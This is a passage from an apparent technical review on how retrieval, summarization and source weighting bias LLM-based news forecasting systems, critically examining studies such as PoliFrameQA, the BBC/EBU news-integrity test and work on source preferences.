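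Chen and Choi (2024), in *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives*, tested how often searches find every side of an argument. They used about 3,200 questions from surveys and debates, most with two opposing answers, and checked whether the first five passages covered all the answers. The best search did so for only about 40% of the questions, though the missing views were mostly available. The combined top 100 passages from several search methods covered every answer for 89% of the questions when drawn from a large snapshot of the web, and for 81% when drawn from pages found through Google.

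When a search found only one side, that side more often supported the proposition in the question. *Beyond Relevance* (2024) reports a similar but modest bias. When someone searched for a topic to argue against it, the top document supported the topic 58.5% of the time.

Chen and Choi tried maximal marginal relevance with eight combinations of search method and document collection. The retrieved passages covered all the answers to a question more often in four combinations and less often in the other four. In one of the better results, the share of questions fully covered rose from 30.6% to 33.6%. In all eight combinations, a smaller share of the passages contained any of the answers.

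Prompting GPT-4 to list possible views and then searching for each one worked better. It improved coverage in six of the eight combinations, three of them by more than a tenth. It requires an extra model call and several more searches per question, and it doesn't search for views that the model doesn't list. The method also finds positions, whereas a forecaster needs the evidence behind them. Giving each position one article would bring back the problems of equal space.

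### Adjusting the results to cancel a lean

If a model already leans to one side, neutral documents may not produce neutral answers. In the political test in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) scored sets of documents and answers from −1 (all liberal) to 1 (all conservative). They trained 120 versions of a small embedding model, connected 40 of them to six language models, and retrieved one document per question. As the documents became more conservative, so did the answers, roughly linearly and at a rate that depended on the language model.

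The documents usually had to lean the opposite way from the model to balance its answers. For Llama 8B, the required lean was 0.40, or about 70 conservative documents for every 30 liberal ones if all of them take a side. Mistral needed 0.53, but Llama 405B needed only 0.04, although its own lean without documents was −0.81. Kim and colleagues describe the answer's lean as the model's own lean plus a fixed fraction of the document's lean, plus an error term. For Llama 405B, the error term must cancel most of the −0.81, since a fraction of the document's 0.04 lean can't. A more natural reading is that answering from a document largely displaced the model's own lean.

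Adjusting the embedding model made its search somewhat worse. On a standard measure of whether the top result is relevant, the score fell from 0.526 to 0.481 for the version that balanced Llama 8B's political answers, and by less for the other models. A developer also has to prepare training examples and recompute the embeddings of every document in the index. The right adjustment differs between language models, so a developer who switches to a new one may have to repeat all of this work.

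Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reordered the embedding model's results without changing the model. They labelled each document by side, tried many arrangements of the sides in the prompt, and estimated how much each position affected the answers. Their method picks from 20 candidate documents per question, maximizing relevance while keeping the predicted lean across all the questions within 0.1 of zero.

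The table shows the results with five documents per question. The gender test used questions whose answer could be either a man or a woman, and a score of −1 means all men. A relevance of 1 means the method kept the five most relevant candidates, and 0 means it kept the five least relevant.

| Model | Political lean before | After | Relevance | Gender lean before | After | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
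| Llama | −0.25 | 0.04 | 0.999 | −0.66 | −0.13 | 0.988 |
| Gemma | −0.14 | −0.13 | 1.000 | −0.42 | −0.25 | 0.972 |
| Mistral | −0.37 | 0.08 | 0.893 | −0.50 | −0.15 | 0.912 |
| Qwen | −0.42 | −0.04 | 0.877 | −0.48 | −0.09 | 0.953 |

When the tests with two and three documents are included, the measured lean was within the limit in 17 of 24 cases. The political method failed for Gemma because the formula predicted a lean within the limit when the actual lean was outside it, so the ranking hardly changed. Gemma also refused to answer a third of the political questions when given five documents. The score counts a refusal as neutral, so a model that refused every question would appear perfectly balanced.

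Reordering is quick, but preparing for it takes a lot of work. Five positions with three settings each give 243 arrangements, and testing each one on 200 political questions requires 48,600 answers per model. Someone also has to decide which side each document supports, which is harder for ordinary news than for the paired political statements used here.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that equal numbers of left and right answers are a sensible target only because they chose questions with no single correct answer. A merger forecast has a correct answer, so balancing encouraging reports against discouraging ones could make it less accurate. The limit applies to the average over all the questions, so strongly liberal answers on half of them and strongly conservative answers on the other half would satisfy it.

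### Selecting articles by how much they help

The most direct alternative is to score articles by whether they make forecasts more accurate. In *From Long News to Accurate Forecast*, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026) did this for electricity demand, the price of bitcoin, traffic and exchange rates. They trained one model to estimate how much accuracy the forecast loses when the system shortens an article heavily instead of lightly. The system then keeps more text from articles with higher scores. A second model predicts whether adding an article will reduce forecast error.

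The next table gives the typical size of the forecasting errors (the root mean square error). Lower values are better, and the rows use different units.

| Series | No news | News shortened without scores | News shortened using scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1,171 | 697 | 382 |
| Bitcoin | 1,108 | 2,008 | 887 |
| Traffic | 36.9 | 40.4 | 34.7 |
| Exchange rates | 28.7 | 7.4 | 5.9 |

Without the scores, adding news increased the errors by 81% for bitcoin and about 10% for traffic. With the scores, adding news reduced the errors on all four series. The improvements are smaller when measured against conventional forecasting programs that don't use news. Liu and colleagues' full system reduced the error relative to the best of those programs by 23% for bitcoin and 17% for exchange rates, but by less than 1% for electricity and traffic.

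This comparison tests how much of each article to keep, not which articles to select. The researchers tested selection only by its speed. The system reached a set level of accuracy in 1.67 steps on average when the second model chose the articles, and in 2.22 when articles were added without guidance. The researchers did not compare the second model's choices with a relevance filter, so how much accuracy a system would gain by replacing one with the other is unknown.

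Training on usefulness also takes a lot of computation and many known outcomes. To train the second model, the researchers made a forecast from every combination of the available articles, or 1,024 forecasts for ten articles and 32,768 for fifteen. The series they forecast produce new outcomes at least daily, but a merger has only one. A misleading article can also push a forecast in the right direction by luck, so it would take many past mergers to learn which kinds of article help.

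A developer without that much data can still make a relevance filter less harmful. The system can search separately for base rates and reserve places for them, so that news that names the companies doesn't displace them. It can also save the articles it drops, restore a random few for some questions, and check whether the forecasts change. If they often do, the filter is dropping articles that affect the forecasts, and the developer can use resolved questions to check whether restoring those articles improves accuracy.

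## Summarizing and combining articles

After filtering, a system usually shortens the articles it has kept and may combine them into one text. Either step can produce a misleading result from accurate sources. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (BBC/EBU, 2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, gives an example in which ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of "the 219 analyzed extreme weather events" of 2024. The source had recorded 219 events but had enough information to investigate only 29, and it found that climate change had intensified 25 of those 29. A reader would infer a rate of 11% from ChatGPT's answer and 86% from the source. Replacing "analyzed" with "recorded" would make ChatGPT's sentence true but just as misleading, because it would still omit that only 29 events were investigated.

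### How a true summary misleads

Qualifications are the easiest thing to lose in a summary. After the 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, the US Geological Survey's model gave a 35% probability that between 10,000 and 100,000 people had died. Gemini reported only that the agency had initially estimated that the toll could exceed 10,000. That is true, but a reader who didn't see the 35% figure might think such a toll was more likely than not.

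A summary can also omit the event that matters most to a forecast. In an answer about efforts to raise the sunken yacht Bayesian, Microsoft's Copilot left out a diver's death almost a month earlier that had considerably delayed the work. In another answer, Copilot cited an article about a radio debate but gave only one of the two opposing views.

Sometimes the summarizer changes the tone. Perplexity wrote that President Trump had calculated his tariffs with a "politically motivated formula", a description that appeared in neither of the German reports it cited.

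The instructions to the summarizer can cause omissions too. Halawi and colleagues' prompt asks for details that help answer the question. A prompt like this saves space, but the summarizer has to recognize what matters from one article alone. Suppose one article about a merger mentions that the buyer's loan offer expires on 30 November, and another says the regulator will decide on 5 December. Neither date looks decisive in its own article, so a summarizer with a 100-word limit might drop both. Together they show that the buyer could lose its financing before the regulator decides.

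### How often journalists found such faults

The examples above (except the merger) come from a test by 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. In May and June 2025, they asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 common news questions, and their journalists rated 2,709 answers. Of those answers, 45% had at least one significant issue.

That figure mostly reflects bad citations. Sourcing was a significant problem in 31% of answers and accuracy in 20%, while 14% lacked context that a reader needed. Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing total, with significant problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% or less for the others. Missing context is the most relevant problem for summaries. It was most common in Copilot's answers, at 23%, compared with about 10% for the others. The Swedish broadcaster SVT suggested that this was because Copilot gave the shortest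 answers. If so, a tight word limit on summaries would carry the same risk.

The journalists also found opinions presented as facts in 6% of answers. For example, Copilot repeated the White House's account of how it had set the tariffs as if nobody disputed it. Among the answers that referred to a participating broadcaster's reporting, 6% seriously misrepresented it by adding a judgment that was not in the original.

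The journalists knew the stories well, which helps with spotting omissions, but they were rating the use of their own employers' work. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% across broadcasters, and BBC/EBU acknowledge that this was probably partly because people applied the scale differently. In the BBC's own ratings, the share fell from 51% to 37% between its two rounds of tests.

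The EBU (2025) said it and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 it was still citing the 2025 results, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The figures therefore describe the assistants as they were in mid-2025. Suzgun and colleagues' test from February 2026 is newer, but it used multiple-choice questions, which can't show what a full answer would have left out.

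### Changes of tone

*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a summary's tone differs from its source's. Four models, all small or old by now, summarized 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 broadcast news interviews. Another model labelled each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. For three of the four models, the summary's label differed from the review's in 14.5% to 16% of cases. For the fourth, Phi-3-mini, it differed in 34.5%. On the interviews, the rates for all four models were between 21.9% and 26.2%.

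At most 0.8% of the interviews changed from positive to negative or the reverse. For every model, more than half of the changes turned a positive or negative text into a neutral summary, including most of Phi-3-mini's 34.5%. This could still matter to a forecaster, since an engineer's alarmed interview about a rocket valve might be summarized as a routine status report. In about a tenth of the interviews, the summary added a positive or negative tone to a neutral original.

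Three labels measure tone only coarsely. A slight shift in tone can move a text from neutral to negative if it was already near the boundary, while a furious text can become mildly critical and still be labeled negative.

Alessa and colleagues also tested whether summaries favour the opening of a text. They split each original into thirds and compared each third's embedding with the summary's. By their definition, between 4% and 8% of summaries were noticeably closer to the beginning than to the middle. The effect is small, and partly reasonable because interviews often begin by introducing the subject. One of the more successful remedies was to summarize each third separately, with equal space, and join the results. This helps keep an important admission near the end of an interview in the summary, but it also gives the ending a third of the space even when it adds nothing.

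*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compared summarization models with human writers. It introduced FIFO, a benchmark of 15,499 one-sentence summaries that 27 models wrote for BBC articles. A summary counts as framed if it gives the story an identifiable interpretation, for example through loaded wording or selective emphasis. For one article, a human editor wrote that a study had found shops in South Africa selling donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. A model wrote that the country "has been hit by a growing scandal" over meat products. A forecaster who read the model's version might expect the government to tighten food inspections sooner.

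Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was framed. An expert independently labelled 320 of the summaries, and agreement with the vote had a kappa of 0.62, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The expert found framing in 77.8% of the summaries the models had voted framed and in 16.3% of the rest. Pastorino and Moosavi used these two rates to correct the totals. For example, if the models vote 60 out of 100 summaries framed, the corrected estimate is 60 × 0.778 + 40 × 0.163 ≈ 53.

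By this measure, human writers framed about 53% of political stories and 31% of stories on health and science. Larger models, such as GPT-4 and Claude, often exceeded the human rates, and nearly all did on politics. Small models were often below the human rates, partly because their summaries were too poor to express a clear interpretation. Further training on the human summaries reduced framing by between 8 and 19 percentage points, so developers can influence framing through their choice of training examples.

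The comparison with human writers is less reliable than the comparison between models. The expert labelled only summaries written by models, but the researchers applied the same correction to the human ones. If the voting models judge human prose more leniently or more harshly, part of the gap comes from that difference in judging. A one-sentence summary also has to leave out much more than one of 100 words, the length Halawi and colleagues allowed.

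### Borrowed language

Retrieved documents can also affect the wording of an answer. *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?* (Salari, Amamou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with research articles on COVID-19. Some promoted treatments that health regulators had not approved, such as hydroxychloroquine, and the rest followed international health standards. The researchers analysed which words tended to occur together, picked 30 texts with the most distinctive language, and had four models answer questions with and without them.

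Answers written with retrieval resembled the chosen texts more closely, both in vocabulary and in their embeddings. Telling a model to stay neutral reduced the resemblance, more in vocabulary than in meaning. The researchers also varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. Resemblance was generally weakest at the lowest temperature, but the differences were small, so lowering the temperature does little to reduce it. For Qwen2.5, whose answers resembled the texts most, the embedding similarity was above 0.85 at every temperature and peaked at 0.864.

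The experiment by Salari and colleagues shows that a model picks up the vocabulary of its sources, but it doesn't show that the model reached a different conclusion. In the ordinary retrieval condition, the prompt instructed the models to use only the retrieved text, so an answer that followed the instruction had to resemble that text. The measures also can't distinguish an answer that endorses hydroxychloroquine from one that reports what its supporters claim. Salari and colleagues acknowledge that confirming the finding may require human readers.

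### Which facts survive when a model combines articles

*Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (Lai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring changes in content. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation.) The researchers gave models three articles on the same issue, one each from a left, a centre and a right outlet, and traced which facts reached the combined answer. Their benchmark, PoliFrameQA, contains 1,907 questions. The articles come from AllSides, a site that rates outlets' political leaning. "Centre" means only that an outlet falls between the other two groups.

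GPT-4o-mini wrote one question for each set of articles, and the researchers kept the set only if each article could answer the question on its own. Anything missing from the combined answer is therefore mostly due to the model's selection. The articles are excerpts averaging 87 words, so the model has to condense only about 260 words. A working system has to condense far more, so the test is easier in this respect.

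#### How the researchers labelled the facts

GPT-4o-mini first answered each question three times, once from each of three articles. Another model split these reference answers into about 71,400 single factual statements. About 47,000 counted as shared because the answer from another side also contained them. Of the facts that came from only one side, about 5,200 counted as biased, meaning that including them could sway a reader's interpretation compared with the other two accounts, even if they were true. The other 19,200 counted as neutral.

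Five annotators judged each fact in a sample of 594 that only one side had reported. All five called "Netanyahu is 70 years old" neutral and "Rod Blagojevich undermined democracy" biased, but many cases were harder. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.46 assuming that random guessers would choose both labels equally often. It falls to 0.29 after allowing for the fact that annotators chose "neutral" about three times as often as "biased". An automatic detector labelled the full collection. On 386 facts held back for testing, its kappa with the annotators' combined verdict was 0.45, compared with 0.35 for a single annotator against the others. These labels are good enough for comparing models over thousands of facts, but not for deciding whether any one fact is biased.

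The "biased fact" label also covers both true details that one side chose to include and, probably, some loaded paraphrases. The annotators were instructed to judge whether a paragraph's wording made a fact biased, but the paragraphs were GPT-4o-mini's answers rather than the original articles. The statement about Blagojevich, for example, reads like an opinion, which could have come from the article or from GPT-4o-mini.

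The totals also depend on a cut-off. The detector labels a fact biased if its score, an adjusted estimate of the share of annotators who would call it biased, is at least 30%. Lowering the cut-off to 25% would add 1,731 biased facts, an increase of a third.

#### Three measures, worked through

Lai and colleagues score a combined answer in three ways:

- **Coverage** is the share of the shared and neutral facts, with duplicates removed, that the answer contains.
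- **BiasRatio** is the number of biased facts in the answer divided by the number of all facts in it.
- **SBias** is the share of one side's biased facts that the answer contains. Each side has its own score.

Suppose the question is why a city cancelled a tram line. Together, the three articles contain ten different facts that are shared or neutral, such as the cost and the date of the vote. The left article adds four biased facts, including that the mayor's largest donor owns car parks. The right article adds two, including that the tram's designer once paid a fine, and the centre article adds none.

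A model's answer contains twelve facts: six of the ten, two biased facts from each side, and two that match nothing in the reference answers. The table compares this answer with one version that drops half of each kind of fact and another that adds twelve more unmatched facts.

| | Original answer | Half of each kind | Padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 6/10 = 0.60 | 3/10 = 0.30 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
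| BiasRatio | 4/12 = 0.33 | 2/6 = 0.33 | 4/24 = 0.17 |
| SBias, left | 2/4 = 0.50 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| SBias, right | 2/2 = 1.00 | 1/2 = 0.50 | 2/2 = 1.00 |

SBias can't be calculated for the centre because it had no biased facts to reproduce. The researchers leave such cases out of their averages. Shortening an answer evenly doesn't change BiasRatio, but padding it lowers BiasRatio without removing any bias.

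#### What the models passed on

The main test covered four open models from 2025 or earlier, plus GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers left out of the rankings because it had written the reference answers. The four open models scored between 0.48 and 0.57 on Coverage and between 0.49 and 0.61 on SBias. They reproduced roughly half of both the biased facts and the other facts, so they neither filtered out the bias nor favored it much.

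Six newer or larger models did worse in this respect. Their Coverage was 0.35 to 0.39, but their SBias scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.66, so they kept biased facts more often than the rest. Some of this gap may come from the scoring. Lai and colleagues suspect that newer models paraphrase more, and a paraphrased broad claim, such as "the approach may be controversial", probably still counts as a match more often than a paraphrased precise detail does.

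According to the paper's abstract, the systems "selectively amplify bias from certain political leanings". The evidence for this is weak. In all four models, SBias was higher for the right than for the centre, but only by 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points, and every model's 95% confidence interval for that difference includes zero. For Llama 2, the interval runs from −1.3 to 7.5 points. Agreement among the four models adds little evidence, since they all answered the same questions and the researchers scored them against the same labels.

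The pattern also failed to hold in further tests. The researchers generated new answers to 100 questions with three of the models, and for two of them the direction of the difference changed between runs. Several of the newer models reproduced biased facts from the centre most often. The researchers describe the gap between right and centre as a consistent tendency, not a significant effect for any one model, and even that is generous. It is safer to conclude that the models reproduce biased facts from every side.

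#### Four remedies and a puzzle

Lai and colleagues tried two prompts, one that defined left, centre and right reporting and asked for balanced coverage, and a brief one that asked for neutrality. They also tried two kinds of further training, both using pairs of answers graded for bias. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a scoring model on such pairs and then trains the answering model to score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the answering model on the pairs directly. The tests used 500 questions.

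| Model and remedy | Coverage | BiasRatio | SBias, left | SBias, centre | SBias, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, none | 0.447 | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.517 | 0.579 |
| Definitions prompt | 0.437 | 0.070 | 0.590 | 0.526 | 0.552 |
| Neutrality prompt | 0.437 | 0.067 | 0.589 | 0.553 | 0.586 |
| RLHF | 0.404 | 0.064 | 0.577 | 0.667 | 0.623 |
| DPO | 0.228 | 0.026 | 0.574 | 0.627 | 0.609 |
| Qwen2, none | 0.540 | 0.100 | 0.598 | 0.610 | 0.596 |
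| Definitions prompt | 0.448 | 0.071 | 0.578 | 0.564 | 0.576 |
| Neutrality prompt | 0.428 | 0.067 | 0.620 | 0.555 | 0.572 |
| DPO | 0.206 | 0.024 | 0.635 | 0.692 | 0.655 |

Every remedy lowered both BiasRatio and Coverage. DPO cut BiasRatio to a third of its original value for Llama 2 and a quarter for Qwen2, but lowered Coverage by 22 and 33 points respectively. Only the definitions prompt on Qwen2 reduced SBias for all three sides, and those reductions are within the margin of error of 5 to 6 points. Lai and colleagues conclude that the remedies lower the density of bias mainly by making answers contain less information, and that they do little to filter out biased facts.

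The Coverage figures support the part about saying less. But an answer that simply says less keeps the same BiasRatio, as the tram example shows. The ratio falls only if the answer loses a larger share of its biased facts than of its other facts, or gains facts of other kinds. Under DPO, the biased facts apparently did not disappear, since SBias rose for all three sides in both models even though the training favoured answers with lower SBias.

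A rough calculation shows that these numbers are hard to reconcile. A question has about 2.7 biased facts on average. If a DPO answer from Llama 2 reproduces 60% of them, it contains about 1.6, and a BiasRatio of 0.026 then requires about 60 facts in the answer. That is about twice as many as in untreated Llama 2 answers, which contain perhaps 25 to 30, judging by their length, so the DPO answers can't contain less information. Padding doesn't fully explain the numbers either if DPO answers had the same limit as untreated ones. That limit was 256 tokens, or about 190 words, which leaves room for only about 45 facts at the usual density.

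Averaging could account for part of the discrepancy. SBias gives a question with one biased fact the same weight as a question with five, so the average can rise while the total number of biased facts falls. The shift would have to be large, though, and the appendix doesn't explain the result or give the length of the answers after DPO. Without those lengths, the DPO results are poor evidence of what the training did.

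The paper's explanation for Llama 2's low BiasRatio, that the model produces fewer facts, has a similar problem. Llama 2's answers averaged 125 words, the longest average among the eight models whose answer lengths the paper reports. A more likely cause is that more of its statements matched nothing in the reference answers, as in the padded tram answer.

Larger models did no better. Llama 3.1's BiasRatio was almost the same at 8 billion parameters (0.118) as at 70 billion (0.120), while Qwen2.5's fell from 0.115 at 7 billion to 0.090 at 72 billion. SBias was higher in the larger models for every side in both families, by 3 to 12.5 points, though several of these increases are within the margin of error. The newest models in the comparison date from 2025, and it includes none of the leading commercial models of 2026.

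### Choices for a developer

The simplest way to avoid a bad summary is to give the judging model the full articles. Fifteen articles of 800 words come to 12,000 words, compared with 1,500 for fifteen summaries. Processing them takes more computation, but the length is well within what current models can read. With the full text, the judging model can find the loan's expiry date in one article and the regulator's date in another. It still has to select which facts to use, and the models in PoliFrameQA left out about half of the facts even though they had every excerpt in full.

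Extracts, which are sentences copied word for word, are a good compromise. Copying prevents a summarizer from adding "scandal" or "politically motivated", and anyone can check a copied sentence against the article. The main danger is copying a sentence without its qualification. A system can reduce this danger by also copying the sentences on either side, and by requiring every number to come with the group it refers to, such as 25 *of the 29 events investigated*.

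If space does require summaries, the developer can choose whether to give the summarizer the question. A summary written without the question can't be skewed towards details that seem to answer it, and it can be reused for many questions. But it may use its 100 words on the article's main story and omit the line relevant to the question. It isn't neutral either, since the summaries in FIFO and in Alessa and colleagues' study were also written without a question. A reasonable arrangement is to write a general summary and add extracts chosen for the question.

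Each claim should keep its attribution, whatever the format. "The White House says the tariffs match those of its trading partners" gives the judging model different information from "The tariffs match those of its trading partners". The most important name to keep is that of the person or body making the claim. Adding the outlet's name can bias the judging model, because models favour some outlets over others. Quotations need a separate check against the source. In *Fair or Framed?*, Yoo and Shin had seven models write news articles from collections of political opinions. In 33% to 38% of quotations, the models changed a supporter's statement to express the opposite view, despite instructions not to distort anything.

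When the articles disagree, a system can write one neutral summary or a separate summary for each viewpoint. Lai and colleagues mention research on both approaches. NeuS, from 2022, combines reports with different political leanings into a single neutral summary, while MoDS, from 2025, aims to give balanced coverage of opposing views on a debatable question. A single neutral text is hard to produce. Yoo and Shin found that models rarely wrote neutral articles even when they received balanced sets of opinions. Separate summaries preserve the disagreement for the judging model to weigh, but they can make a view held by one source seem as well supported as the majority view unless each summary states how many independent sources support it.

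A developer can also sort facts the way PoliFrameQA does. For the merger, the system would first list the facts that several independent reports agree on, such as the price and the regulator's timetable, and then the facts that appear in only one report, each with its source. A fact that only one outlet reported may be an exclusive or a slanted detail, and the judging model is more likely to identify which if the list shows that no other outlet reported it.

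## Weighing sources that conflict or repeat one another

Suppose three articles report that a regulator will approve a merger and a fourth reports that it won't. How much these articles should change a forecast depends on how reliable the four sources are and whether the three that agree did their own reporting. Language models respond to source names and to the number of documents on each side, but they sometimes favour a well-regarded name over better content, and they can treat rewrites of one report as independent confirmation.

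### Documents that contradict the model's training

When a document contradicts what a model learned in training, the document's wording affects which one the model follows. *Investigating Context-Faithfulness in Large Language Models* (2024) gave models evidence for answers that conflicted with their memorised ones. On one set of questions, models given three sentences of evidence kept their memorised answers less than half as often when those sentences included paraphrases of the key claim. Adding new details had less effect than paraphrasing.

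Naphade (2026) ran a broader test in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* using GroupQA, a collection of 15,058 web documents and 1,635 contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. Naphade searched Google for pages supporting each answer, had two models label the side each page took, and kept the most relevant paragraph from each page without its source's name. A typical question has about nine paragraphs, split almost evenly between Yes and No. Four models answered first from memory and then with all the paragraphs, and changed between 10% and 22% of their answers. Since the evidence was nearly balanced, they often had no good reason to change.

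Naphade concludes that larger models shift their probabilities less. Across ten Llama and Qwen models, the average shift on the fitted curve is 0.18 for a model with 1 billion parameters and about 0.12 for one with 70 billion. Size accounts for just under half of the variation. The paper also reports that an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model shifts ten times as far as Llama 3.1 70B. That comparison is less reliable than the fitted curve, because the two figures almost match the change in each model's average probability of Yes, where shifts towards Yes cancel shifts towards No. A Gemini model barely moved on that measure, yet it changed more answers than any other model.

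It is sensible for a larger model to change its beliefs less in response to sources if it has learned more about the subject. This would be a fault on a question about last week's news, but GroupQA doesn't test questions like that.

### Documents that contradict each other

The order of conflicting documents can affect a model's answer. When Naphade gave Llama 3.1 70B one paragraph on each side, it was 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer if the paragraph supporting that answer came first. Zhang and Stadie found a much larger effect when they gave current forecasting models two invented articles that pointed in opposite directions. The models gave a confident forecast that followed one article rather than becoming more cautious, and swapping the order could reverse the forecast. They mentioned the conflict in their written reasoning but did not account for it in their forecasts.

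A model's explanation also doesn't reliably show which document affected its answer. Naphade asked Llama 3.1 70B which paragraph would change its answer most if removed, then removed each one in turn. The model was right on 26% of 200 questions, compared with about 11% for guessing among nine paragraphs. Developers can learn more by repeating the judgment with the documents in different orders. If the forecasts differ widely, they depend on document order, and averaging them is better than relying on any one.

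### Which sources models favour

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open models on facts about invented people, buildings and organisations. Each model saw two tables that gave different but equally plausible values for one detail, such as a person's date of birth, and had to choose one value. The researchers then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how the probability of each answer changed. They used 7,440 conflicting pairs and showed each in both orders. Because the facts and sources were invented, the models could not rely on memories of either.

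Eleven of the 13 models favoured government agencies and newspapers over named individuals and social media users. Government agencies ranked highest overall. All the models tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title had only weak effects. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", only one model gave it more than half the probability, even when no sources were named and nothing else favoured one table over the other.

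A model's statement about which source is more credible does not reliably predict which one it will choose. Schuster and colleagues compared models' stated preferences with the preferences the models showed when choosing between tables. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the two were significantly opposed.

Khan, Amani and colleagues (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, 2026) attached the names of different real outlets to news stories with the same meaning, then asked 12 models from six providers which story had higher journalistic standards. The larger models generally had stronger preferences and largely agreed on how to rank the outlets.

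The researchers then used real coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides. For each event, a model chose among articles from a left, a centre and a right outlet, with the outlets' names hidden, shown or swapped. Showing the names substantially changed the choices of most larger models, generally in favour of left and centre outlets. Models chose right-leaning articles more often when the articles carried the name of a left or centre outlet. Telling the models not to favour any source made little difference, and sometimes increased the preference for left and centre articles.

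In *Media Source Matters More Than Content* (Dai, Cao and colleagues, 2025), five models answered 1,340 questions about events of 2024 and cited their sources. For each question, they received one left-leaning and one right-leaning excerpt of about 90 words each. The left-leaning excerpts' share of citations ranged from 52.5% for Qwen2.5-7B to 55.3% for Qwen2.5-14B, a lead of 4.97 to 10.64 percentage points over the right-leaning ones. This lean is small compared with the imbalance in what deployed chatbots cite, but it arose when both sides were equally available.

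Removing the outlets' names reduced the lean, and swapping them largely reversed it. GPT-4o could identify an article's leaning 64% of the time from the text alone and almost always from the outlet's name. Dai and colleagues also told the models to keep their answers and citations unbiased, but this made the lean worse in nearly all cases.

Authorship labels can also affect which sources a model favours. In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) told three models whether a human or an AI had written each document. This changed how well the models attributed their answers to the right documents by 3 to 18%, and the models could favour documents labelled as human-written. Earlier research had found that models may prefer AI-written text, so a label might counteract that preference.

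Citing a source or choosing an article is different from making a forecast. Of these four studies, only the one by Schuster and colleagues measured which of two conflicting claims a model accepted.

### When a name is good evidence

Favouring one source over another can be sound reasoning. Suppose one outlet is right about regulators' decisions 90% of the time and another 60%, and they disagree about whether the regulator has approved a merger. If both answers were equally likely beforehand and the outlets err independently, the odds that the first outlet is right are (0.9 × 0.4)/(0.1 × 0.6) = 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%. A model that ignored which outlet made each claim would stay at 50%.

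An outlet's record is a reason to trust a claim only if it covers claims of the same kind, and models take some account of this. When Khan and colleagues had models recommend papers for a seminar, the models chose those labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time if the subject was health, but 19% if it was computer vision.

The source's name also has to be genuine. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed source changes how much weight models give to evidence, even when nothing in the text confirms that the source is real. Models can also fail to recognise a genuine source. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons under its ordinary name, but in only 53% under its X handle.

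A source's name should matter less when the text contains direct evidence. If an article reproduces a regulator's signed decision, the outlet's general reputation adds little. A model is prejudiced when it gives the name more weight than better information it has available.

Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, found that source preferences can lead a model to pick a result that meets fewer of the user's requirements. They tested 12 models in live searches for products, hotels and academic papers. In each pair of results they compared, one met one more requirement than the other, and they moved each result through every position in the list. The models picked the worse result a median of 68% of the time when it came from a source they preferred and the better one came from a source they avoided, 19% when both sources were neutral, and 2% when the preferred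 and avoided sources were swapped. These figures cover only cases where the model picked exactly one of the two.

The political experiments are harder to judge. Neither Khan and colleagues nor Dai and colleagues compared the models' preferences with the outlets' records for accuracy. A model that follows a swapped label may be making a reasonable inference from false information. Having to choose one article can also exaggerate a preference, because a model that rates one outlet slightly higher might choose it every time. To separate inference from prejudice, a developer would need to check whether the model's preference follows each outlet's record for accuracy on the subject.

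### A study in which names made no difference

Lu and Zhang (2026) conclude in *The Corroboration Illusion* that a forecaster built on Qwen2.5-7B ignores where information comes from. They gave it invented articles supporting Yes on 500 questions with known outcomes. The articles raised the average forecast by 0.215 when attributed to major news agencies, 0.212 when attributed to obscure sites, and 0.214 when attributed to outlets common in the news collection.

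The model's small size is an unlikely explanation. Schuster et al. and Dai et al. also tested Qwen2.5-7B, and source names affected its choices in both studies.

The summarizing step is a more likely explanation. Lu and Zhang's system reduced each article to at most eight bullet points before the model made a forecast. The prompt called for specific information that would help a forecaster, but not for the publisher's name, so the forecasting model may never have seen it. A system's forecasts can therefore be unaffected by publishers' names even though the model inside it would respond to them if it saw them.

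The task also differed from the other experiments, where a model had to choose between conflicting documents and a name could decide the choice. Here, all the added articles supported the same answer, and a name may have added little to their detailed claims. Repeating the test with the names kept in the summaries and one article on each side would show which explanation is right.

### Five rewrites of one report

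Suppose the merger has a 10% chance of happening, and a news agency reports that the regulator is about to approve it. Such a report is three times as likely to appear if the merger will happen as if it won't, so it triples the odds from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a 25% chance.

Now suppose five outlets rewrite the report without doing any reporting of their own. A system that treats each rewrite as new evidence multiplies the odds by three five times:

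(1/9) × 3⁵ = 243/9 = 27, or a probability of 96%.

The correct answer is still 25%. Over many such questions, forecasts of 96% would average a Brier score of about 0.70, compared with 0.19 for forecasts of 25%.

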